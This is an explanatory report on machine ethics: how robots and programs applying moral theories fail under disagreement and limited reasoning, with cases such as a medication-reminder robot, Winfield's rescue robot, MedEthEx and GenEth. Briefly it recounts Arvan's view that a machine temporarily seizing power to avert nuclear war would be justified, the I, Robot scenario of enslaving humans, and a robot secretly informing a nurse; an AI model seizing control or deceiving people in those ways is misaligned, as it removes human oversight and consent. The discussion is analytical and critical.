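# How machines that follow human moral theories fail when the theories disagree and reasoning is limited

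## Moral theories, limited reasoners and what counts as a failure

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. For example, a robot that helps care for an elderly woman at home reminds her each evening to take a heart tablet, and one evening she refuses. She is of sound mind, and the tablet matters to her health. The robot can accept the refusal, remind her again in an hour, or message her nurse. Accepting the refusal respects her wish but may put her in hospital, while messaging the nurse protects her health but bypasses her decision. The robot has only a partial medical record, and it cannot put off the choice because waiting is already one of the options.

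The case is invented but close to real designs. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) discusses a healthcare robot that learns from examples when its duty to protect a patient's health should outweigh its duty to respect the patient's autonomy. The paper contrasts this robot with a machine that watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin once the estimate reaches a set level. The insulin machine's factual problem is hard, but its moral problem is trivial because it has a single clear rule to follow, whereas the healthcare robot has to find the rule. Cave and colleagues measure the difficulty of a moral problem relative to the machine's resources and inputs, so the same question can be easy for one machine and very hard for another.

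The obvious way to help the robot is to give it a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. But people have devised many such theories and never settled on one, and no machine has the time, information or computing power to apply one perfectly.

### Putting morality into a machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters their workings. An ethical impact agent has effects that are good or bad for people, like a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals but has no internal representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process moral information about many situations and work out a reasonable answer when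 principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

For the tablet robot, the distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters most. If its designers wrote the rule "message the nurse after the second refusal", they did the moral thinking and the robot is an implicit agent. If the robot weighs the refusal against the medical risk, it is an explicit one. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest. The choice also affects how a machine goes wrong. An inspector can read a fixed rule and object to it before the robot is used, whereas a machine that works out its own answers can reach one its designers never considered. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006),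 in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that engineers already struggled to predict how complex systems would act in new situations, partly because no single person understood the whole system.

Cave and colleagues caution that "ethical" can describe either a machine whose behaviour is morally acceptable, which they call ethically aligned, or a machine that can reason about ethics. A cash machine that never cheats anyone behaves acceptably without any ethical reasoning, and a machine that reasons about duties and harms could still do something dreadful. Machine ethics in their narrow sense tries to improve machines' behaviour by giving them ethical reasoning, but the reasoning may not improve it.

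Designers can supply the reasoning in two ways. In the top-down approach, they write principles into the program, and the machine works out what those principles imply for each case. The tablet robot might start from "respect the choices of competent adults" and "prevent serious harm", plus a rule for conflicts between them. In the bottom-up approach, designers supply example cases, perhaps several hundred refusals, each judged by experienced nurses, and a learning algorithm finds a pattern that it can extend to new cases. People can inspect written principles, but someone has to define a word like "serious" in terms that a sensor or database can register. Learned patterns handle detail better, but it is often hard to tell what the machine has learned. Many designs combine the two approaches. The large language models of the 2020s learn most of their moral habits from human text and feedback,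 though some developers also train them on written principles.

The routes also differ in what they can capture. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) observe that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. In inverse reinforcement learning, a bottom-up technique, a machine infers people's preferences by watching how they behave. If the tablet robot learned this way from a ward where tired staff habitually overrode their patients, it would learn to override patients too, and the observations could not show whether doing so was defensible.

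Both routes therefore need an outside standard of good behaviour. Allen and colleagues point out that a good chess program wins games and a good search engine finds what its users want, but that moral behaviour has no clear task specification. Moral theories are the most systematic attempts to write one.

### Three families of theory

Consequentialism makes the rightness of an act depend only on its consequences. The best-known version, utilitarianism, tells the agent to bring about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a missed tablet brings a 2% chance of a hospital stay and that the robot scores a stay at −100. Accepting the refusal then scores 0.02 × (−100) = −2. Suppose also that a message to the nurse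 cuts the risk to 0.5% but causes the woman some annoyance and loss of control, which the robot scores at −1. The message scores 0.005 × (−100) − 1 = −1.5, so the robot should send it. If the robot scores the annoyance and loss of control at −2 instead, the message scores −2.5 and the robot should not send it. The decision depends on a number that the instruction to produce the best consequences does not supply. Consequentialism still appeals to engineers, because, as Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains, a robot can estimate consequences by running a simulation inside itself, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot on either of the other two families of theories.

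In deontology, acts are right or wrong according to duties, rights and rules, so an act can be wrong even when it has the best consequences. The most famous example is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Many deontologists would treat the woman's refusal as a different kind of consideration from her annoyance, because it marks the decision as hers to make, and a slightly higher risk of hospital does not justify overriding it. Others, following the British philosopher W. D. Ross, accept several duties that can each give way to a stronger one, which leaves the designer to say which is stronger and when. Putting rules in a strict order of priority avoids that question but has drawbacks. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and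 they require obedience only where it does not conflict with that first law. A robot following them would immediately override the woman's refusal. Moor described a more general problem, which is that a robot that applied the first law thoroughly might roam the world looking for harms to prevent, or block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

In virtue ethics, an agent decides how to act by considering what a person with character traits such as honesty, courage and kindness would do. Aristotle, the theory's classical source, held that people acquire these traits through practice and need practical wisdom to apply them. A kind and sensible nurse would probably ask the woman why she did not want the tablet, and might learn that it makes her dizzy at night. Neither the sum nor the ranking of duties above produced the option of asking her. The theory's weakness for a programmer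 is that it provides very few instructions. It is better suited to machines that learn from examples, but then someone must choose whose conduct to learn from, and that choice requires the same practical wisdom that the machine lacks.

### The standard and the steps

Each of these theories can serve as a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right whether or not anyone can work it out in time. A criterion differs from a decision procedure, which is the series of steps an agent follows to choose. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, pointed out that navigation is based on astronomy, but sailors take an almanac to sea with the calculations already done. Similarly, a consequentialist can approve of a robot that never estimates consequences, provided that its simple rules lead to better results than its estimates would.

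A machine's moral theory therefore can't be identified from its code alone. A consequentialist designer may have chosen a simple rule about second refusals because it had the best results of twenty rules tested. A robot that constantly calculates consequences may do badly by the consequentialist criterion if its probability estimates are poor. A mistake in the procedure is also not evidence against the criterion.

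Philosophers have mostly worked on the criterion. Allen and colleagues remark that philosophers typically studied moral agency without worrying whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* lists as one of the field's open questions whether utilitarianism, Kant's imperative or Asimov's laws provide practical procedures at all. Builders need an answer because a machine can only run a procedure.

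Moral reasoners would need shortcuts even if everybody accepted the same criterion. Herbert Simon, an American economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers have limited information, attention and power to calculate, a condition he called bounded rationality. Simon's agent sets an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and takes the first option it finds that meets it instead of searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Colin Allen applied a similar idea to morality, arguing that there is not enough time in the world to compute every consequence of an act, even with perfect information. Better sensors and fuller records would give the tablet robot more facts but no more time to think, and more facts can even make the calculation longer. For some moral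 problems, the work grows so fast with the number of options that faster hardware hardly helps. Allen concluded that moral agents need dispositions to react acceptably without deliberation, and that slower, principled reflection can then strengthen or correct those dispositions.

Moor granted, for the sake of argument, that no algorithm tells people exactly what to do in every situation. He replied that people manage to act ethically anyway, and that computers in other areas often find acceptable answers where no method yields the best one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machine ethics is hopeless without perfect calculation, but it is weakened by moral disagreement over what counts as good enough. Limited reasoning forces a machine to use thresholds, and in chess, a program that settles for a decent move can still check its results against the score. A tablet robot that settles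 for "low enough risk" or "not too intrusive" is applying thresholds that people would set in different places, and some deontologists would deny that a violation of a right is ever small enough to be acceptable.

### Disagreement between people, uncertainty within an agent

Moral disagreement is a lasting difference between people or theories over what is right, even where they agree on the facts. Two nurses who argue about the tablet because one thinks a missed dose is harmless have a factual dispute, which a pharmacist can settle. If they agree on the risk but still differ over whether to override the patient, their disagreement is moral, and more pharmacology will not resolve it. Cave and colleagues see no reason to expect that philosophers, let alone the public, would all accept a single account of ethically aligned behaviour. They note that societies still reach compromises that people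 will accept, using courts, votes, mediation and public consultation.

Moral uncertainty is a single agent's uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Uncertainty and disagreement can each occur without the other. A nurse working alone may be unsure which theory is correct, while two nurses who disagree may both be entirely sure of their views. An uncertain agent can express its uncertainty as credences, which are weights between 0 and 1 that it gives to the theories and that sum to 1.

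Moral uncertainty and moral disagreement are different problems, though people who build machines often treat them as one. Suppose a company's engineers give the tablet robot a credence of 0.7 in some form of consequentialism and 0.3 in some form of deontology. The robot can now reason with its uncertainty, but patients, families and nurses still disagree as much as before. A patient who holds the view weighted at 0.3 can reasonably ask who chose that figure and by what right. Besides the question of how an agent should act given its own beliefs, disagreement raises a question of legitimacy that can't be resolved by any setting inside the machine.

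### Brundage's case against a guarantee

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Miles Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of the agents and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes from intelligent systems. A robot that handled every refusal perfectly could still leave the woman lonelier if her family visited less because the robot was there.

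Brundage's claim that machines can't be guaranteed to behave ethically is modest on its own. Human nurses can't be guaranteed to either, and Moor had already written that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be ethically competent. Brundage's three grounds for the claim matter more, because they call for different remedies. Computing power has grown enormously since 2014, which eases the computational limits to some extent, and better data and better models of the world should reduce the errors that come from complexity. Neither improvement would make a Kantian and a utilitarian agree, so a machine could improve for decades on two of the three grounds and still do things that many thoughtful people consider wrong. The thesis also leaves open how often machines will fail and whether anyone can predict the failures, which are the questions a designer most needs answered.

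### What "failure" can mean

Counting failures requires a standard, and the choice of standard is part of the dispute. The working distinction below is this report's own and is not established in the literature. It separates three things people may mean when they say a machine failed morally.

A breach occurs when a machine breaks the theory it was given. The tablet robot's designers told it to respect every competent refusal, but it messaged the nurse because its speech recogniser transcribed "no" as "now". Testers can detect a breach without settling any moral question, just by comparing the machine's conduct with its instructions. The comparison is harder when the designers supplied a procedure instead of a criterion. If the robot is programmed to message the nurse after two refusals, and does so on an evening when the woman refused because she had already taken the tablet, it has followed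 the procedure without serving its purpose. A machine that learned from cases may have no stated theory to break.

A machine may also do what every plausible theory condemns, which can be called a consensus failure. The robot hands the woman a second tablet because its record is out of date, and the double dose makes her ill and benefits no one. Cave and colleagues mention a cash machine designed to steal its users' bank details, and it would be hard to find a serious theory that approves of that either. The cash machine does what its designers wanted, so a consensus failure need not be a breach. The weakness of the definition is that someone has to decide which theories are plausible, and for almost any act, a long enough list will include a theory that supports it. In practice, the main families of theories agree on many acts, for different reasons, and testers can do a lot of work on those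 acts before it matters exactly which theories are on the list.

The remaining possibility is a contested failure, where the machine does something that is wrong under some plausible theories and required under others. For example, the robot messages the nurse even though a competent adult clearly objects. On the first set of numbers above, a utilitarian would say that it had to, while a deontologist who puts her right to refuse first would say that it wronged her. If the robot had stayed silent, the utilitarian would have objected instead. A tester can establish which theories the act is wrong under, how serious the wrong is under each, and who is harmed. Someone who believes in one true moral theory may object that this category merely reflects our ignorance, since the act was either right or wrong. That may be so, but the tester has no way to know which it was and still has to report a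 result.

Moor's own proposal for evaluation has the same problem. He suggested judging a robot either by comparing its decisions with those of people or by asking it to justify them, and he preferred justification because people often disagree. That preference makes sense for contested cases, where agreement with one group of judges would prove little. But a modern language model can write equally persuasive defences of messaging the nurse and of leaving her alone, so a good justification is weaker evidence of competence than it seemed in 2009. People whose moral theory condemns the act would also still count it as a failure, however well the machine justified it.

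## Machines that follow a single moral theory

Critics of every moral theory have collected cases in which following it exactly leads to something dreadful. People who hold the theory rarely do the dreadful thing, because they notice that something has gone wrong and make an exception, often one they could not have written down beforehand. A machine makes only the exceptions that its program or training contains, so it can actually do what philosophy students discuss as a hypothetical. If many hospitals bought the same model, this could happen in all of them.

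### Adding up consequences

In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked out how a program could follow hedonistic utilitarianism, the version that counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each person an act affects, the program needs to know how intense the pleasure or displeasure is (on a scale from 2 down to −2), how many days it lasts and how probable it is. The score of the act is

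total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone affected, and the program picks the act with the highest score. The Andersons expected a machine to do this better than people, who tend to guess, to favour their friends and to overlook some of their options. They still preferred a different theory, partly because this one can sacrifice one person for the greater good of the rest.

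A simple example with made-up numbers produces that result. Suppose a robot manages a hospital's supply of a scarce drug. One patient is halfway through a long course, and the remaining doses would treat five others. Stopping his treatment gives him 30 days of severe suffering with probability 0.9, which scores −2 × 30 × 0.9 = −54. Stopping also spares each of the others 30 days of milder suffering with probability 0.8, which scores 1 × 30 × 0.8 = 24, or 120 for all five. The total is +66, so the robot stops his treatment. He never agreed to this and has been relying on the drug, but the formula doesn't account for either fact.

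Philosophers usually discuss a starker case, in which a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses his organs to save five. A utilitarian can reasonably reply that people would avoid hospitals that did this, and more of them would die in the end. The machine accounts for this only if someone assigns a number to lost trust and includes it in the calculation. In the drug case, a penalty below 66 would not change the machine's choice.

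Designers also have to choose what to count as happiness. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, lists several meanings that utilitarians give the word, including pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, the satisfaction of well-informed preferences, and a list of objective goods. The choice can change what the tablet robot does. On the earlier numbers, accepting the refusal scored −2 and messaging the nurse scored −1.5, of which −1 was the woman's annoyance and loss of control. If only felt displeasure counts, the robot can avoid that −1 by messaging the nurse without telling the woman. The secret message then scores 0.005 × (−100) = −0.5, which is better than both alternatives. A robot that counts preferences would still subtract something even if she never finds out, because she did not want the nurse told. It might therefore not send the secret message.

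### A robot with two people to save

In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu at the Bristol Robotics Lab tested a consequentialist robot in a physical arena (*Towards an ethical robot*). They gave an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot, a simulator called a consequence engine, which it used to predict the results of its possible actions and the likely movements of everything else in the arena. Other e-pucks stood in for humans, and a hole served as the danger. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the robot scored each action using a weighted sum of four things: how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it left a human in danger, and how close it took the robot to the humans.

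The robot normally avoided collisions. If its simulation showed one "human" falling into the hole, however, it could choose to drive towards that "human", at some risk to itself, and rely on the other machine's collision avoidance to make it turn away. The experimenters then sent two "humans" towards the hole. The robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs, including both in 9%, and rescued neither in about 42%. It never fell in itself.

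Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield* reports that in several runs the robot went back and forth between the two "humans" until it had saved neither. Winfield (2014) called one such run "dithering" in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The scoring probably explains much of this. Two "humans" at equal risk produce nearly equal scores, so a small change in position can make the other rescue score slightly higher. A person would pick one of the two, perhaps for no reason, and run to help, but a weighted sum of present dangers includes nothing for continuing a rescue already under way.

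The hesitation is a breach in the sense defined earlier, because by the robot's own standard saving either "human" is better than saving neither. It is therefore a weak argument against consequentialism. But it shows that a theory that ranks two rescues equally can leave a machine with no way to choose between them, whereas human rescuers pick one without noticing that the theory hasn't settled the choice.

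The experiment is now old, and it used toy-sized robots and a very simple danger. Winfield described the robot as only minimally ethical and did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical in any formal sense. Three years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of no other robots with even limited moral principles except the Andersons'. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes two follow-ups. One used Nao humanoid robots, which sampled some of the available actions instead of checking all of them. In the other, Dennis and colleagues replaced the numerical score, a weighted sum, with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. This change matters morally because badly set weights could in principle let a robot's progress towards its own goal outweigh a person's danger.

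### Duties that conflict or run out

A deontological machine removes forbidden acts from its options and chooses among the rest. Adding a rule can shrink the set of permitted acts and can never enlarge it, so rules that are sensible one by one can together forbid everything. Suppose the tablet robot has three:

- never press a competent adult who has refused treatment;
- never share a patient's private information without her consent;
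- never stand by while a patient comes to serious harm.

When missing a tablet would certainly do serious harm, the machine has no permitted action, because reminding the woman again breaks the rule against pressing her, messaging the nurse breaks the rule about privacy, and accepting her refusal breaks the rule against standing by.

The machine's next step depends on a programming detail that nobody may have thought of as moral. A program might stop with an error message, take the first act on its list or repeat its last act. Stopping amounts to accepting the refusal, because the woman still goes without her tablet. A nurse in the same position would also have to break a rule, but she would choose which one and probably apologise for it.

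When duties conflict, a machine that reasons in formal logic can derive absurd new ones. If the robot derives both that it ought to message the nurse and that it ought not to, the simplest logic of obligation combines these into a duty to do something impossible. From that, the robot can derive a duty to do anything at all, including handing over the whole bottle of tablets. Logicians have built systems that block this derivation, but these systems don't settle which of the two duties the robot should follow.

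Rules can also fail to cover a case. None of the three rules above applies if the woman misses the tablet, with no serious consequences, and asks the robot to tell her daughter that she took it. Many programs permit whatever no rule forbids, so this robot could lie for her. Its designers can close the gap by adding a rule against lying, but each added rule leaves fewer permitted acts in other situations and makes it more likely that one of them will have none.

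A Kantian machine could still face this problem, even though Kant's imperative offers a test for any principle of action instead of a fixed list. The philosopher Thomas Powers suggested that such a machine could check each new principle for contradictions with those it had already accepted. The principles it accepts would then depend on the order in which it considers them. A robot that starts with "keep patients' secrets" might reject "warn the nurse of danger", but if it started with the warning, it might reject secrecy instead. Powers recognised that the machine would need rules of priority, which Kant's test does not supply.

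Designers can guarantee in several ways that at least one act remains permitted. One is to rank duties strictly, which has the drawbacks already described for Asimov's laws. Another is threshold deontology, which keeps its rules until breaking one would prevent enough harm, such as a certain number of deaths, but Arvan points out that there is no agreed list of thresholds. Designers can also combine theories. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a system with a deontological mode and a utilitarian mode. The system translates each case into logical statements and compares them with a fixed set of rules. Whoever decides when such a system switches modes makes the most important moral decision in the program.

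### Learning the balance from ethicists

The Andersons built on W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which can give way to one another. They wanted a machine to learn from examples which duty is stronger and when, rather than specifying this themselves.

Their program MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and doing good. The Andersons rated each act from −2 to +2 on how far it satisfied or violated each duty, which produced 18 possible cases. They supplied the right answer for four of these cases and used inductive logic programming to find a rule that fit those answers. Under the resulting rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting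 it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good.

In the other 14 cases, the rule also gave the answers that the Andersons took to be the consensus of ethicists. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated the rule explicitly before. A second system, EthEl, used the rule to remind patients to take medication and to decide when a refusal was serious enough to contact an overseer. A doctor entered the most harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, with similar figures for the lost benefit. EthEl then increased the weight of those considerations as the hours passed, until notifying the overseer became preferable to leaving the patient alone.

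This improves on a fixed ranking because the rule is short enough for a nurse to read and dispute, and because the same duty can take priority in one case but not in another. However, the test covered only one dilemma, two acts and three duties. It also depended on ethicists agreeing about each case, because the learning method searches for a rule that covers every case in which an act is the better choice and none in which it is the worse one. If one ethicist thinks the health worker should try again and another thinks the worker should accept the refusal, the same case belongs in both groups and no rule can meet both requirements.

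Designers then have to leave the case out, follow the majority, or look for a difference they missed. The Andersons' method allows for new duties and finer scales, which helps if the ethicists disagree because one of them has noticed something the numbers don't capture, such as the patient's fear of side effects. It does not help if they see the same facts and duties but weigh them differently. If designers leave the case out, the machine may still meet it later, and the learned rule will return an answer with no sign that the experts were divided. For example, the MedEthEx rule, read literally, protects every fully autonomous refusal, even one that will kill the patient, which many doctors would accept but a strict utilitarian would not.

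The Andersons acknowledged that a machine's ethics could not be more complete than accepted ethical theory, and hoped that machines would seldom have to act in disputed areas. That hope is reasonable for some tasks. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked ethics experts to apply utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care (which centres on relationships and dependence) to two scenarios. In one, an older adult sorted pills with a robot, and in the other, a child played a game with one. When the older adult performed badly at the high-risk pill task, the experts' answers under most of the frameworks were cautious about deception, and so were the judgements of ordinary adults. This is some evidence that theories converge when the stakes are high and the question is familiar. It is weaker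 evidence about the experts' own views, because the survey asked them to apply particular frameworks, not to say which one was right.

GenEth, the Andersons' later and more general system, applied the method to areas such as assisted driving. Its answers matched those of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan objected, with some justification, that many of the questions were easy, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the driver's lane. He also objected to scoring by the percentage of matches, since a machine that agrees with people 99% of the time is unacceptable if the other 1% includes atrocities.

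### Copying good people, and other people

Few people of exemplary character leave enough data to train a virtuous machine, so designers are more likely to use the conduct of people in general. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots search the web for common opinions and behaviour, arguing that most people behave ethically without having studied ethics. That is probably true most of the time. But a robot that imitates people will also pick up their ordinary lies, favouritism and impatience, and a patient may reasonably want a machine to behave better than the average person.

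Arvan gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was producing racist and genocidal messages in less than a day. He considers the objection that its designers had trained it to use language, not to behave morally, and that some users had fed it abuse on purpose. He replies that wrong targets and bad data are exactly what worry him. This seems right, but the example doesn't show that a system trained on carefully chosen moral judgements would do the same. Arvan also predicts that more capable machines will magnify human faults because they will be better at achieving their goals. He supports this prediction with an argument and the plot of the film *Ex Machina*, but gives no measurements.

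A robot can learn the wrong lesson even from excellent examples. Suppose a kind nurse on the woman's ward presses her to take the tablet, because the nurse knows from years of friendship that the woman refuses when she is frightened and is grateful afterwards. The nurse's virtue lies in her judgement about this particular woman, but the record of her conduct shows only that she pressed a patient who had said no. A robot that lacks the nurse's knowledge may learn from that record that good nurses press patients.

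Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die, and concluded that moral reasoning involves more than learning from cases. People sometimes decide that an example they learned from was a mistake, and he argued that they seem to need principles to do so. A machine that cannot question its examples depends on its designers having chosen every one well.

### Arvan's trilemma

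Arvan brings these failures together in an argument about meaning. To apply any moral principle, a machine has to interpret words such as "harm", "consent" or "innocent". He argues that designers can fix the interpretation, give the machine some freedom to choose one, or let it learn one from human behaviour, and that each option has bad results.

A machine is too rigid if its moral rules have fixed meanings. Kant held that people should never treat humanity merely as a means, and a cautious programmer might translate this as "never start using physical force against a person". A robot with that rule could not drag someone off an unsafe bridge. If the programmer takes Kant's ban on lying literally, the robot will tell a murderer where his victims are hiding. Kant also wrote that coercion is right when it prevents someone from hindering another's freedom, and a rule based on that passage would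 allow the lie. But people coerce one another all the time, so the same rule could justify a machine taking control of everyone. Arvan argues that adding exceptions does not solve the problem because people do not agree on what the exceptions should be.

A machine whose rules have flexible meanings can interpret them in ways that nobody intended. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer forbidden to let humans come to harm concludes that it must enslave them because free humans harm one another. A programmer could exclude that interpretation, but Arvan replies that an absolute exclusion would again be too rigid. He describes a future crisis in which a machine could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone only by temporarily seizing power, which he thinks would be justified. Many people would rather no machine ever had that option, and their disagreement with him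 supports his point that nobody knows how much freedom is right.

If the machine learns its meanings from human behaviour, it copies human failings, as the chatbot did, and its designers may be unable to predict which ones.

Arvan illustrates the argument by imagining GenEth assisting the driver of a family car. The driver brakes to avoid the car in front, but a distracted driver behind will hit the family's car and start a pile-up that may kill six people. GenEth could prevent this by steering into a car in the next lane, which carries close friends of the family, and killing their three children. Arvan says that GenEth would almost certainly steer, but its principle, as he sets it out, does not clearly support this. The principle prefers one act to another if it does better at staying in lane, preventing collisions, or preventing imminent harm. Steering does better at preventing imminent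 harm, since three deaths are fewer than six, but braking does better at staying in lane, so each act would count as preferable to the other. This is still a failure, but it is more like the conflicting duties above than the ruthless calculation Arvan had in mind.

The three options cover the designs Arvan was criticising, but they leave out others because he treats flexibility as a single setting for the whole machine. Designers can set it separately for each word in a rule. The tablet robot can treat "never give two doses within twelve hours" as absolute and still have room to judge what counts as distress. A mixed design can fail in both of Arvan's ways, but its designers choose where each kind of failure is possible, and they can keep the absolute rules for matters on which all plausible theories agree. MedEthEx also fits his scheme awkwardly, because it learned from verdicts about what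 people should do, while his objection to learning is aimed at machines that copy what people actually do. A machine can also hand a disputed question back to a person, which has drawbacks that a later section examines.

As a solution, Arvan proposes giving machines a capacity he calls mental time-travel, the ability to imagine possible futures, including ones in which they regret an act because of how others react to it. Such a machine would identify the people around it who try to avoid coercion, help one another and bargain fairly. It would learn the range of meanings those people accept for a word like "harm", choose within that range, and adjust when they object. In a car, it would take the wheel to avoid the hay bale, because nearly everyone approves of that, but would leave the driver in control in the case of the two families.

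Arvan himself raises the difficulty that "coercion" and "fair" need interpreting as well. He answers that the machine would interpret them as people do when they reason properly. But the trilemma arose because people disagree about where proper reasoning about these words would lead. In the abortion debate, which he uses as an example, each side could accuse the other of coercion and exclude it from the community whose opinion counts. The trilemma is more convincing as a description of three common ways to fail than as a proof that every design must fail in one of them.

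### Can a machine act well without being moral?

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken because ethics cannot be reduced to a code. Arvan cites the philosopher Julia Annas, who rejected the idea that morality could work like a computer manual, with a complete list of rules and exceptions. He adds that a good reason for acting in one situation may not be a reason in another, and that it may be impossible to turn values such as love and friendship into rules. If this is right, any finite set of rules will eventually give a wrong answer. Incomplete rules can still be useful, though. Hospitals work from them every day and rely on staff to notice when a written rule does not fit.

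Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes a deeper objection. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam ends treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live for another ten years, in poorer health. Adam follows the advice of an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would recommend, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although they wouldn't object to using an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage. The interest is the same whoever calculates it, but the decision about his father is Adam's own, and so is any remorse, however good the advice was.

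Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind their words in a way that a machine cannot, because it has no life of the relevant kind and no face or body that could show whether it was sincere. He also thinks no one could make sense of a machine's life being blighted by guilt. He concludes that machines cannot be ethical or act ethically, whether they follow rules or learn from examples.

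The Andersons had already answered an objection of this kind by distinguishing doing the right thing from being responsible for it. They argued that free will and intention may be necessary for blame, but that a machine can do what is right, and cite an acceptable principle for it, without either. Winfield took a similar view of his own robot. He told Elektor that being programmed to behave ethically did not make the robot unethical, but that, unlike adult humans, it could not choose whether to behave well. In his article for Robohub, he made the even more modest claim that such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration without being able to choose the right action all things considered.

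Sparrow's argument allows for that. He accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect, and that designers can build machines that do better or worse at goals set in advance. A robot can avoid giving the woman a second tablet without being capable of remorse. His argument has practical force on the question of who is responsible when the robot chooses to message her nurse. He holds that the designers or users are, even in situations they did not foresee, and that when enough is at stake, this may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

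## Errors from limited foresight and missing facts

A machine can apply an acceptable moral theory correctly and still do harm because it stopped calculating too early or lacked a relevant fact. The tablet robot may correctly calculate that one missed dose is nearly harmless, but not that accepting a refusal tonight makes another more likely tomorrow. Or it may have no record of the dizziness that explains why the woman keeps refusing. These errors usually occur together, but a modeller can separate them by giving an imaginary planner complete information and limiting only how much of it the planner can use.

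### Breadth, depth and moral regret

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) model a moral situation as a network. The nodes are the people or groups who matter, and the links show who directly affects whom. An act sets off changes that spread along the links. A welfare function gives each state of the network a number, and the value of the act is the sum of those numbers over all future moments, with each moment counting slightly less than the one before. An agent without limits would calculate this sum for every possible act and choose the act with the highest total.

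A limited agent can save effort by merging several people into one node, but then it has to treat them all alike. Its breadth, b, is the total number of nodes and links left on its map. The agent can also stop adding up value after H moments, where H is its depth. Moral regret is the value of the best act minus the value of the act the agent chooses, both measured by the full, unlimited sum.

The cost of the agent's reasoning is

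cost = αb + βbH^p,

where the first part pays for storing the map and the second for running it forward. The constants α and β are positive, and p, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the cost climbs with depth. If the agent has a fixed budget, a broader map leaves less for looking ahead. When the budget is large compared with the cost of storage and p is 1, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth. The formula leaves out the work of comparing alternative plans, whose number can grow exponentially with depth.

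### A moderator that looks two steps ahead

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the model with an online platform of five accounts: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" that is the only link between the two camps. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates, and it spreads along the links. A moderator can sanction any account once, at the start. A sanction immediately cuts the account's polarisation to 0.2 and its influence on others to a tenth. It also creates resentment, which pushes polarisation back up and fades by only 5% at each step. Welfare falls as polarisation and disagreement between linked accounts rise, so every score is negative and the best is closest to zero.

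| Depth (H) | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At a depth of 2, the moderator sanctions the connector along with the extremists, because this closes the bridge between the camps and the benefit appears at once. But the connector has links to everyone, so its resentment gradually reaches the whole network. A planner that looks ten steps ahead sees this and leaves the connector alone. The shallow planner's regret is about 0.32. (The paper's formula would count three moments at H = 2, while the printed values add up only two. Including the third gives −0.372 and −0.177, which leaves the ranking as it was.)

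Doubling the planner's depth from three moments to six would not have corrected its error. With the paper's parameters, the heavier sanction already scores worse at the third moment, but its early lead is so large that the running totals do not cross until the seventh.

Merging nodes can cause the same loss. If the planner's map has a single node for "troublemakers" that covers the two extremists and the connector, the planner must sanction all three or none, so it cannot choose the best act. Even with unlimited depth, it sanctions all three and loses 0.32.

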